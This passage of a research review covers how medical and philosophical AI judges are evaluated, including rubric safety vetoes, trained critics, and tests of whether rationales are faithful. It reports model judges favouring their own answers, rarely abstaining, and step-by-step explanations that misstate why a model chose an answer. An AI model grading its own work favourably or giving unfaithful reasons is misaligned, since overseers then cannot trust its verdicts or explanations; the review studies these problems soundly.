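The most preferred model had the highest rate of harmlessness failures, while one of the least preferred was among the safest. Across all 12 models, the preference scores and harmlessness failure rates in the paper have a correlation of about −0.06, so one reveals almost nothing about the other. (The paper's own figure gives −0.61, which the listed values do not reproduce.)

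However, the models did not all answer the same questions. Some also had to interpret electrocardiogram images, and most of those answers failed. Elhassan and colleagues therefore warn against reading the table as a safety ranking.

Their analysis of individual comparisons avoids part of this problem, because both answers respond to the same question. Differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than differences in harmlessness and accuracy did. The researchers call the first group "surface" features, which understates their importance. An incomplete medical answer can be dangerous, and completeness is the largest category in HealthBench. If both answers are safe, clinicians also have good reason to choose the clearer one.

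The data still support separate safety ratings. When a clinician prefers one answer but rates the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers propose reversing the preference before ranking the models. A rubric can have a similar effect if it gives safety its own criteria and assigns them enough points.

### A veto instead of deducted points

An answer that gives dangerous advice can still outscore a safe one if it earns enough points elsewhere. For example, a thorough reply about metformin might earn 10 of 12 points but lose 6 for recommending half the usual dose, for a score of 0.33. A brief reply that only refers the daughter to her father's doctor might earn 2 points, for a score of 0.17.

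Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, remove this trade-off. They compare the number of safety violations first, then the weighted medical criteria, and finally a bonus for qualities such as empathy. The brief reply wins because it has no violation. For reinforcement learning, they use a reward with the same purpose:

reward = medical score with bonus, capped at 1 + β − λ × number of violations

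The penalty λ is at least 1 + β. If the cap and the penalty are both 1.2, an otherwise perfect answer with one violation scores 0, the same as a safe answer that meets no medical criterion. A slightly larger penalty would make the unsafe answer score lower than the safe one.

This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall accuracy by 22.3 percent and its safety compliance by 21.7 percent on the project's own benchmark. As in ClinAlign, a machine drafted the rubrics. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples in the prompt for later drafts.

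A veto makes grading errors more serious, because a good answer loses its whole score if the judge mistakes a sensible warning for dangerous advice. Geng and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's labels matched experts' labels in 93.2 percent of cases overall. But safety criteria make up only 230 of the 5,505 criterion-level comparisons in the benchmark, so a judge could do badly on them and still have a high overall rate.

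### Judges that favour their own answers

A rubric also leaves room for the judge's own preferences. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the rank the other seven judges gave the same answer:

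self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, self-preference is 2. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. Because every judge ranked the same answers, a model can't get a high value merely by writing better ones.

One explanation is that a model recognizes and favors its own style. Another is that it relies on the same mistaken information when it judges as when it answers, so it misses its own errors.

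The bias appeared even when the authors' names were hidden, which is a standard precaution, and revealing them reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Self-preference also persisted with and without a rubric. That rubric had five broad scales, such as accuracy and usefulness, and the judges did not have to follow it in their rankings, so this is a weak test of whether narrow criteria like HealthBench's would prevent self-preference. However, Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-preference even with yes-or-no criteria.

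They recommend panels of judges from different model families. When the ranks from all eight judges are averaged, a model's preference for its own answer moves that answer up by 1.22 ÷ 8 = 0.15 places, and leaving that model out of the panel removes the effect. Panels may also need to leave out other models from the same family. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, by Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other families did. Models also favoured answers from a different model in their own family in five of six comparisons. Most medical studies have yet to follow this advice, since *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges in 134 studies.

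Narrow criteria are the other main remedy, because they leave less to the judge's taste. In the comparison by Ismail and colleagues, each criterion contains one claim, and three model graders agreed with the experts on 92.8 to 94.6 percent of 552 decisions. If the graders marked as many criteria "met" as the experts did, kappa would be about 0.85 to 0.89, well above the rough estimate of 0.6 for MedThink-Bench. However, experts reconsidered their decision whenever at least two graders disagreed with it. If the final labels include those changes, the reported agreement is higher than the initial agreement.

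### Judges that rarely abstain

Philipp and colleagues had physicians and language models assess 3,800 German answers to clinical questions and allowed both to abstain when unsure. Physicians abstained more often as questions became harder. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers (about 19), and the two strongest never abstained.

The strongest judges were otherwise close to the physicians. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.71 when the researchers tested each physician against the others. A judge this accurate may have less reason to abstain, but it still makes mistakes and doesn't flag which verdicts a physician should check.

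Disagreement between judges can partly replace the missing signal. A benchmark could have judges from two or three model families grade each criterion and send the disputed ones to a physician, starting with those that concern safety. The physician would also need to check a small random sample of unanimous verdicts, because models from different companies can make the same mistake.

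## Medical and conceptual-reasoning critics: expert scores compared with written reasons

HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. Other teams have trained judges with little or no expert prose, using labels, numerical ratings or critiques written by a language model. Three of these judges assess medical text, and none was trained on critiques written by clinicians. A fourth assesses philosophical arguments and was trained on experts' ratings.

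### A French judge trained on yes-or-no labels

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge answers to French medical questions. Given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, it outputs 1 if the two answers are equivalent and 0 if they are not. The prompt forbids any explanation. The researchers chose this format partly because it requires little effort from the clinician.

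One clinician labelled 100 answers from a medical version of Qwen3-4B to questions from a study website. The researchers added 42 non-equivalent examples, made by swapping answers, and 42 equivalent ones, in which GPT-4o had paraphrased the reference. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on these 184 examples, first to imitate the labels and then with GRPO, which rewarded it for matching them.

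For the test, five models answered 100 other questions, and a physician specializing in neurovascular medicine labelled the 500 answers. Only 150 were equivalent to the reference, so a judge that always outputs 0 (not equivalent) would be right 70 percent of the time. Kappa corrects for this kind of chance agreement. The values below are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Answers it called equivalent | Accuracy | F1 | Kappa |
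|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 409 | 47.0% | 52.6% | 0.15 |
| After imitating the labels | 353 | 54.2% | 54.5% | 0.21 |
| After GRPO as well | 183 | 71.4% | 57.1% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63 | 76.6% | 45.1% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 | 76.2% | 52.6% | 0.38 |
| MedGemma-27B | 207 | 71.8% | 60.5% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 130 | 77.6% | 60.0% | 0.45 |

With 184 examples, the small judge came close to much larger models, though none of these models agreed well with the physician. It improved mostly in the first column. The untrained model accepted nearly everything, and training made it stricter, but it is less clear that training made it better at telling which answers deserve acceptance. Its accuracy improved significantly, but the gains in F1 and in correlation with the physician's labels were not statistically significant (p = 0.13 and 0.11 in the paper's permutation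 tests).

Belmadani and colleagues also conclude that training made the judge less sensitive to which model had written an answer, but their detailed results don't support this. The judge's F1 for the five answering models ranged from 43 to 56 percent before training and from 44 to 62 percent after it, so the spread widened. The trained judge recognized 76 percent of the equivalent answers from a model that writes about 1,900 characters per answer, but only 31 percent of those from a model that writes about 120.

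One published example shows what is lost when an expert gives a label without a reason. The question is how to perform an indirect laryngoscopy, an examination of the voice box, and the reference answer specifies a mirror or a flexible scope passed through the nose. Gemma's long answer has the examiner place an otoscope, an instrument for looking into ears, yet the physician labelled it "equivalent". The physician may have made a mistake, or may have decided that the rest of the answer covered the essentials. A judge model trained on the label alone can't learn which it was, and anyone who audits the judge later can't find out from the label either.

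### Med-CoDE: critiques from GPT-4

In *Med-CoDE*, Gupta, Aizawa and Shah (2025) trained a critic that writes reasons, but GPT-4 wrote the reasons it was trained on. Two medical models answered questions from standard exam collections. GPT-4 compared each answer with the correct one, wrote a critique of about 59 words and graded the disagreement as none, low, moderate or high. The resulting dataset has 38,819 examples.

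The critic combines Phi-3-mini, which learned to write a critique from the question, the correct answer and the answer being graded, with BERT, an older and much smaller Google model that learned to turn the critique into one of the four grades. If BERT reads only the critique, as the paper's description implies, the grade has to come from the critique. This is an advantage over the judges trained on HelpSteer3, some of which wrote reasons that contradicted their own verdicts. It is still unknown how Phi-3 arrived at the critique.

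People reviewed 265 of GPT-4's critiques and found about 240 of them accurate. On 265 examples with human labels, Med-CoDE chose the right grade 71.7 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 78.1 percent of the time. The paper does not describe the labellers' medical training. The weights that the researchers used to balance the uneven grades in training suggest that nearly half of the examples were "high", so a critic that always chose "high" might score close to 50 percent.

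The grades measure distance from an exam key, not medical quality. When asked what AIDS is, one model gave the full name and then described the disease's cause, spread and prevention. GPT-4's critique describes the explanation as accurate but still grades the answer as "low" disagreement, because the key contains only the full name. A patient might find the extra information the most useful part of the answer.

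### MedVAL: manufactured errors

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) trained critics to check a machine-written text against its source, such as a summary against the radiology report it summarizes. Their method, MedVAL, needs no reference answer and no physician labels for training. Physicians instead helped define a four-level risk scale. A text at level 1 needs no expert review. Review is optional at level 2 and required at level 3, and at level 4 an expert must rewrite the text.

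GPT-4o then produced the training data. For each source, it wrote a clean text and a second one with errors of a randomly chosen severity, following instructions based on the scale. It also graded both texts and listed their errors. The method keeps a pair only if the grades fit the request closely enough:

consistency = 1 − (c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²) ÷ 6

Here δ is the requested severity, c is the grade for the clean text and p is the grade for the damaged text, all on a scale of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. A pair needs a consistency of at least 0.9 to pass, and 1,131 of 2,000 examples passed.

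This filter can pass a pair even when GPT-4o's grade differs from the requested risk level. Suppose the request is for a moderate-risk error (0.67), and GPT-4o grades the clean text 0 and the damaged text 0.33. Consistency is 1 − (0.34² + 0.34²) ÷ 6 = 0.96, so the pair passes. The trained model then learns GPT-4o's grade, which means that expert review is optional. That grade may be correct, because the inserted error may be milder than requested, but GPT-4o may also have underrated its own error, and no physician checks the grade.

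For the test, twelve physicians graded 840 texts on six tasks, without being told which errors the researchers had requested. The table shows each model's F1 for the four risk levels and the share of unsafe texts (levels 3 and 4) it flagged.

| Model | Four-level F1, before | After | Unsafe texts flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 46.5% | 67.0% | 78.8% |
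| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 52.7% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.4% | 54.0% | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 58.7% | 83.5% | 79.2% |

All five models improved on the four-level scale. In one case, a radiology report gave no indication of pneumonia, but the machine-generated summary read "Suggestive of pneumonia". A physician rated the error high risk. Before training, GPT-4o missed the contradiction and rated the error low risk. After training, it identified the contradiction.

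The main safety result is weaker. The average F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts rose from 66.2 to 82.8 percent, but much of the gain came from Llama-3.2-3B, which initially flagged almost nothing. Without that model, the average rose from 78.9 to 83.3 percent. GPT-4o became better at recognizing safe texts but missed more unsafe ones, which is the more dangerous mistake in a hospital.

Most of what the small models learned appears to come from GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B reached 51.1 percent after training on GPT-4o's unfiltered examples and 52.7 percent with the filter, but only 43.3 percent when it generated and filtered its own examples. A model trained on GPT-4o's examples can also inherit errors that GPT-4o doesn't detect.

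The researchers had language models insert the errors in the test texts using the same four instructions as in training, so a model could score well by recognizing how language models insert errors. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the models also improved on average on three tasks absent from training, and GPT-4o's accuracy on a separate collection of medical errors rose from 58.0 to 63.3 percent.

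Aali and colleagues had the physicians identify the errors in each text and grade the risk, but the main scores are based only on the grades. The same data could show how often a trained critic gives the right grade but identifies the wrong error.

### Ratings of philosophical arguments

In medicine, the judge usually has a reference answer or source document to check against, but in philosophy it does not. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that people can often agree on the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. The dataset, LMCA, pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of those texts, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. The first version had 951 rated critiques. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that LMCA now has 1,461 critiques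 and 2,140 expert ratings, and that it comes from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. These include centrality (whether it attacks something the position depends on), strength (how well the attack succeeds), correctness, clarity and an overall score. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

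1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Aunt Dahlia is right about everything she believes.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, since premise 1 only reports what someone believes. Another critique locates the moral claim in premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, with a fluent explanation of how premise 1 covertly introduces moral content.

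The separate scales preserve part of the experts' reasoning without any prose. The failed critique has a centrality of 1 and a strength of almost 0, which means that it addresses a central point but does almost nothing to weaken it. The scores don't show why the critique fails.

Rating even a short position and critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes, far longer than many written justifications take in other datasets. Much of that time goes into understanding the argument, so writing a sentence of explanation might add little. When experts disagreed widely, it was usually because they had read the position or the critique differently. In a test with 52 critiques and up to six raters, discussion reduced nearly all large disagreements to 0.3 or less. The dataset mainly records the scores, not the reasons raters gave in those discussions.

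### A judge that outputs one digit

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post by the team behind LMCA, describes a judge trained on these ratings. The team had few written comments, and argues that writing out exemplary reasoning is much harder for experts than rating a critique. It therefore trained Qwen 3.6-27B to output a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Training moves those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so a digit close to that rating is penalised less than a distant one.

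The team measures how often the judge puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, and weights each error by the gap between the expert's ratings. If an expert rates the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, the penalty is 1 for reversing them and 0.5 for rating them equal. If the expert rates two critiques 0.43 and 0.45, the penalty for reversing them is 0.02.

Writing out its reasoning hardly helped the untrained Qwen model, whose error was 0.100 with reasoning and 0.108 without. Training helped more. The team divided the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained judge beat the untrained one on the held-out critiques every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, which did write out its reasoning. Longer training may close more of it. On one of the five divisions, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data,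 and to 0.053 after twelve passes through a slightly smaller set of 262 critiques.

The improvement was mostly on critiques that the experts considered nearly worthless (rated 0.1 or lower). The table covers one test set.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Average rating, untrained judge | Rated 0.9 or higher, untrained | Rated 0.9 or higher, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
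| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. The team selected some of the machine-written critiques because other judges overrated them or disagreed about them, so the dataset somewhat exaggerates this weakness.

Cooper and colleagues warn that most machine-written critiques in LMCA are weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. The judge could therefore have learned to mark down machine prose instead of learning to assess philosophy, and it would still put many pairs in the right order.

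To test for this, the team had the judge rate reworded versions of the critiques and Mandarin translations. The improvement remained with the reworded critiques, which rules out simple memorization of phrases. On the translations, the trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. The version trained for twelve passes did almost as well in Mandarin (0.055) as in English (0.053), so the earlier failures may be due to too little training.

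A shortcut could still remain undetected by both tests, because a long critique usually stays long after rewording or translation, and a generic objection stays generic. The team acknowledges that such superficial cues could remain. Measuring the improvement among machine-written critiques alone would be more informative, because spotting the author wouldn't help there. Another test could use deliberately bad critiques that experts write in their own style.

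The single-digit score makes this harder to settle, because a judge that gives the first Aunt Dahlia critique a 0 may have understood premise 1 or may just mark down short objections. The team hopes to use such judges as reward models and expects the models trained against them to find exploits. A written critique would at least give a developer something to inspect when that happens.

### Reconstructing reasons from labels

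When experts have left only labels, a language model can generate possible reasons for them. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) does this for ratings of short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. The original raters ranged from crowd workers to professional translators, and none of the tasks was clinical.

The researchers give a reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, the rating guidelines and a text, and the model generates reasoning and a rating from 1 to 5. They run it 16 times on each text and keep the first attempt whose rating matches the human one. They treat the reasoning in that attempt as an approximation of the human rater's thinking. If no attempt matches, they have no reasoning for that text.

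They used the results to train a small reasoning model with 8 billion parameters to write the reasoning and then the rating. They also used the results to improve the guidelines for larger models that they couldn't train. A language model condensed samples of the reasoning into step-by-step instructions. It also turned typical remarks for each rating, such as a complaint about an incoherent plot, into more detailed descriptions of the five levels.

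Agreement with human raters improved in both cases. The table gives Kendall's tau, the measure of rank agreement used for MedThink-Bench, averaged over eight rating tasks.

| Rater | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.197 |
| Small model, trained on ratings alone | 0.191 |
| Small model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and the ratings | 0.281 |
| Four larger models, original guidelines | 0.316 |
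| Four larger models, guidelines refined with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.361 |

The larger models also agreed more with each other when they used the refined guidelines. One story had a human rating of 2 for complexity. Claude gave it a 1 and DeepSeek a 3 with the original guidelines, but both gave it a 2 with the refined ones. On how engaging a story is, however, the trained model's tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048, and the larger models agreed less with each other.

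These results seem to contradict the dementia study by Su and colleagues, in which writing a rationale before the label lowered accuracy. But the starting point was different, because the small model here had already learned to reason before answering and training on ratings alone removed that step. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result in the second row to this. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the inferred reasons from that of letting the model reason. Training on reasoning that the researchers had not matched to human ratings would help to separate them.

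### Whether an inferred reason can replace a real one

Matching the human rating is a weak test of the reasoning. A model that picked one of five ratings at random would match the human at least once in 16 attempts for 97 percent of the texts (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The formula for lucky verdicts from the start of this reference also applies to the attempts that the method keeps. If the model has sound grounds in half of its attempts on a text and guesses in the rest, 17 percent of the matches are lucky. If it has sound grounds in only one attempt in ten, 64 percent are lucky. The method is therefore least reliable on texts that the model rarely judges on sound grounds, which are also the texts where a human explanation would be most valuable.

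Even a sound reconstructed rationale may not be the rater's actual reason. In the metformin example, the physician could have labelled A as better because B's dose is dangerous, because A explains the drug's build-up, or because A sounds warmer. A language model asked to reconstruct the physician's thinking would probably pick the first reason, because it is the most respectable. If the physician had responded to the tone instead, the reconstruction would hide that the label was careless.

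Many of the texts have no single line of reasoning to recover, because several people rated them and the researchers used the median score. Three people can give a story a 2 for three different reasons. Zhang and colleagues suggest inferring reasons for each rater separately, or showing raters several machine-written rationales and asking which comes closest to their own thinking. The second option would take less work than having raters write out their reasons, but the rationales they are shown could anchor their answers.

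As with machine-drafted rationales, this matters most for an answer key. Scoring against a key built from inferred reasons would measure agreement between two models, and the key couldn't include facts that were available to the physician but not to either model, such as a local drug shortage. Clearer guidelines, however, are useful if they make raters more consistent, regardless of where the reasons came from.

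Zhang and colleagues did not compare the inferred reasons with real ones, because their datasets contained none. The comparison would be possible with HelpSteer3, the source of the human critiques in RM-NLHF and EnGRICH. Researchers could hide the annotators' comments, infer reasons from the preferences alone and count how many of the annotators' points the inferred reasons include. They should also score the discarded attempts. If attempts that reached the wrong preference recover nearly as many points, the label provides little information about the annotator's reasons.

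## Trial matching and sepsis care: whether a rationale explains the model's decision

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an expert's approval shows that a rationale is plausible, not that it is faithful. Checking the stated reasons against the patient's record can confirm that they justify a decision, but not that the model relied on them to reach it.

Two medical systems from autumn 2026 relate rationales to decisions in opposite ways. A system for sepsis care writes its rationale after other components have chosen the treatment, and its developers don't present the rationale as an explanation of that choice. VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials, uses a logic solver to derive the decision from the stated conditions.

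### A rationale for a treatment already chosen

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a system that recommends a dose level for each every four hours. It works in three steps:

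1. Proposal: a language model trained on clinicians' recorded treatments reads the patient's current measurements. It gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of five vasopressor levels and five fluid levels, and the system draws eight proposals from them.
2. Selection: a numerical model, trained on which past patients survived, estimates the long-term value of each proposal. The system prefers proposals on which the model's two internal estimates roughly agree, and picks the one with the highest value.
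3. Explanation: a separately trained language model reads the chosen treatment and up to four recent sets of measurements, and writes a rationale.

Suppose the first model gives three treatments probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the value model ranks the least likely one highest. If all three pass the agreement check, the system recommends that treatment whenever it appears among the eight draws, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83. The value model therefore makes the first model's least likely treatment the usual recommendation. The model that writes the rationale never receives the value estimates, so it can't describe their effect.

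A language model, not clinicians, wrote the rationales used for training. It explained clinicians' recorded treatments with access to each patient's full course and outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes, checked the statements against measurements available at the time, and put the rest into a fixed format, which gave 2,464 training examples. They acknowledge that some hindsight may remain. The explanation model learned from these reasons for clinicians' choices, but it now writes reasons for choices that a value model makes.

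Pei and colleagues kept the treatment and explanation modules apart so that no explanation could change a treatment. The separation also prevents training for better explanations from altering the treatment probabilities, which they need to estimate the system's value from old records. They also worry that readers may mistake a justification produced together with a recommendation for evidence of benefit. The triage model Reason2Decide also explains after it decides, but the same model does both.

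A clinician can use the sepsis rationale to check whether the cited measurements are correct and whether the treatment suits them. In the paper's example, the system recommends continuing a high dose of fluid although the patient has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a lot of fluid. A reviewer who sees the measurements with the recommendation lowers the dose, but still can't learn from the rationale why the value model preferred the high dose.

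The researchers tested whether the rationales change with the patient's condition. For example, mentions of shock became more common as lactate rose. But the researchers counted a mention only if the rationale also cited an abnormal value of the relevant measurement, so some of this increase comes from the counting method.

The rationale also doesn't show how uncertain the value estimates are. On a scale where survival counts as 1 and death as −1, the system scored 0.88 and the clinicians' estimated policy scored 0.67. These scores come partly from weighting past patients by how well their treatment matched the recommendations. Few matched well, so the weighted sample is equivalent to about two of the 500 test patients. At a second hospital, the difference between the system's score and the clinicians' could have been due to chance.

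### VERDICT: a decision derived from its reasons

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduces VERDICT, which decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models translate the trial's criteria into logical conditions and look up the patient's value for each. If the chart has no value, a written policy may supply one. The table applies this method to the father from the metformin example and an invented diabetes trial.

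| Trial requirement | Patient's value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Observed in the chart |
| eGFR of at least 30 | 24 | Observed in the chart |
| No insulin in the past three months | No insulin | Assumed under a policy for undocumented drugs |
| Able to attend monthly visits | Unknown | Unresolved |

An SMT solver then makes the decision by checking whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. It finds that the father's eGFR of 24 conflicts with the minimum of 30, so he is ineligible. A related solver searches for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision. The paper calls these the pivotal conditions, and here the only one is an eGFR of at least 30. Finally, a language model puts the results into words.

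The paper sets four requirements for an accountable decision. It uses "faithful" mainly to mean that the system discloses its assumptions. This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, though the paper's test of faithfulness is closer to theirs. The table compares VERDICT with matchers that use only a language model. The ratings come from one clinician who compared VERDICT with ZSPM, a matcher that assesses each criterion in turn.

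| Requirement | What enforces it | Measure | VERDICT | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The solver's derivation, with links to the chart | Rating for traceability to the chart (1–5) | 5.00 | 4.25 |
| Faithful | A record of every assumed value | Decision changes once the stated reasons no longer hold | 84% | 27–65% |
| Consistent | Written policies for missing information | Agreement with the decision the policies require | 100%, given correct inputs | 71–81% |
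| Actionable | The solver's search for pivotal conditions | Rating for actionability (1–5) | 5.00 | 3.12 |

The language models' consistency figures come from the most favourable set-up, in which the models received verified conditions and the value the policy assigns to each gap in the chart. Their decisions still differed from those the policies required in 19 to 29 percent of cases.

VERDICT was also the most accurate system, although the margin was sometimes small. On 552 patient–trial pairs, it had an F1 of 0.900 with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.884 for the best alternative. On 363 pairs from another collection, it had an F1 of 0.828 with GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.776.

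The solver guarantees only that the decision follows from the conditions it receives. If a language model misreads the chart, the decision will be wrong even though the solver's logic is valid. Of the 59 errors the researchers traced in the smaller collection, 10 came from misread criteria and 31 from assumptions about missing information that differed from the benchmark's.

Such assumptions can change whether a patient is judged eligible. One trial required a scan confirming a blood clot in the lung. A 65-year-old man had symptoms of a clot, but his chart mentioned no such scan. VERDICT classified him as eligible, although his age was the only inclusion criterion it could confirm, and listed 12 items to check at the screening visit. ZSPM classified him as ineligible because the scan and other results were missing. VERDICT's list lets a clinician see that the disagreement is about how to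 treat missing information, and overrule the assumption.

### Removing the stated reasons

To test the language models' reasons, the researchers had GPT-5 edit the charts of patients a matcher had rejected, so that the stated reasons no longer applied. A second GPT-5 prompt screened out faulty edits. The matcher then assessed the edited chart. If its stated reasons had caused the rejection, it should now accept the patient. VERDICT went through the same procedure, including a fresh reading of the edited chart. A clinician reviewed a sample of the edits, and the last column corrects for those the clinician considered invalid.

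| Matcher (with GPT-4.1) | Decision changed | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56–95) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.0% | 72.7% (65–82) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41–61) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44–67) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40–68) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17–30) |

Even when asked directly what would have to change to alter its decision, a matcher was often wrong. VERDICT's lead over step-by-step reasoning is uncertain because the clinician accepted only 7 of its 15 sampled edits, compared with 86 of 103 for the other systems. VERDICT changed its decision on 4 of the 7 accepted edits.

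This test mainly measures whether the stated reasons are complete. If a patient fails two criteria and the rationale includes only one, fixing that one should not change the decision, even though the stated reason was real. A matcher could also score well on the test by listing every possible obstacle, because the editor would then remove them all. VERDICT avoids this padding by searching for the smallest set of changes.

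### One clinician and a panel of five judges

The larger collection had no eligibility labels, so the researchers used the majority vote of five GPT-5 judges with differently worded prompts. The prompts contained rationales from all five matchers compared, so the labels may not be fully independent of the systems they were used to assess. VERDICT also did best on the smaller collection, which has human labels.

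One clinician judged 32 pairs before seeing the panel's verdicts and disagreed with the panel on 15. The clinician then reviewed those 15 again with the judges' reasoning and one to three matcher rationales that supported the panel's verdict. The clinician changed four verdicts to match the panel's, changed ten to "ambiguous" and kept one. In many of the ambiguous cases, the chart lacked a required fact, which the panel left to be checked at the screening visit.

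After this second review, with the sample weighted to resemble the full collection, kappa was 0.97 if ambiguous cases count as agreement and 0.67 (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.93) if they count as half agreement. The sample deliberately included many disputed pairs, so 15 disagreements out of 32 overstate the panel's error rate. But the kappas may overstate independent agreement, because the clinician had just read the arguments for the other side and may have moved towards them, as in the studies of anchoring. The same weighted kappa for the clinician's first verdicts would be more informative.

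The clinician also compared 32 pairs of rationales without knowing which system had written them, and preferred VERDICT's in 24 and judged five to be ties. In eight of the 32 pairs, only the competing system had reached the same decision as the panel. The clinician still preferred VERDICT's rationale in five of these eight, which were rationales for the wrong decision if the panel was right.

### Specialists' ratings of faithfulness

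In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) had four specialists rate faithfulness directly. The researchers studied models that predict outcomes such as death from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. Their method traces a prediction to groups of measurements with labels such as "Progressive AKI" (worsening kidney injury). An older method, integrated gradients, scores each measurement separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the results of both methods into short explanations.

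The specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, compared 50 pairs of explanations. To assess faithfulness, they saw the analysis behind each explanation and judged which explanation represented its analysis more accurately. Their agreement was no better than chance (kappa −0.06). One specialist called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie, and another never called a tie. Agreement was also low on which explanation would be more useful for deciding what to do next (0.18).

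By majority vote, 42 pairs were ties, so most of the texts may have been about equally faithful, and the low kappa doesn't mean that specialists would miss a blatant misstatement. Still, the specialists had an easier task than someone who audits a language model by reading its rationales, because they could compare each text with its source, while the auditor can't see the computation behind the rationale. If specialists can't agree even when they have the source, a single expert's impression that a rationale is faithful has little value.

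Wording also influenced the ratings, even though the analyses of the predictive model were the same each time. A GPT-4o judge preferred the new method's texts for their clinical concepts by 33 to 15, but by only 24 to 23 once the researchers removed the labels and descriptions. The older method won 39 to 11 when a language model first summarized its results. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with enough clinical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source.

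### Tests for unfaithful reasons

Researchers can test an explanation by changing something and observing the model, rather than relying on how the explanation reads. One test is to plant a cue, such as a hint at the answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. This approach became prominent in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Turpin and colleagues. Bolla and colleagues cite that paper and 2023 work by Lanham and colleagues as evidence that step-by-step explanations can misrepresent why a model chose an answer.

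The medical hint experiment described at the start found the same problem in ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, less often, Claude 4.1 Opus. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler cue, placing three solved examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer. No explanation mentioned the pattern, but when B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2 percent of the time. The omission is not evidence of unfaithfulness, because the pattern hardly influenced the answers. A planted cue can test whether an explanation is faithful only where it changes the answer, and a model that mentions one cue may still leave out others.

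A second test alters the evidence the explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues blanked out one cited element of the question at a time, and only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer. They report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they consider a sign of unfaithful reasoning. But they calculated the first rate over the questions the model initially got wrong and the second over those it got right, and ChatGPT initially got only eight of 100 wrong. Overall, accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points for all three models, so the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected.

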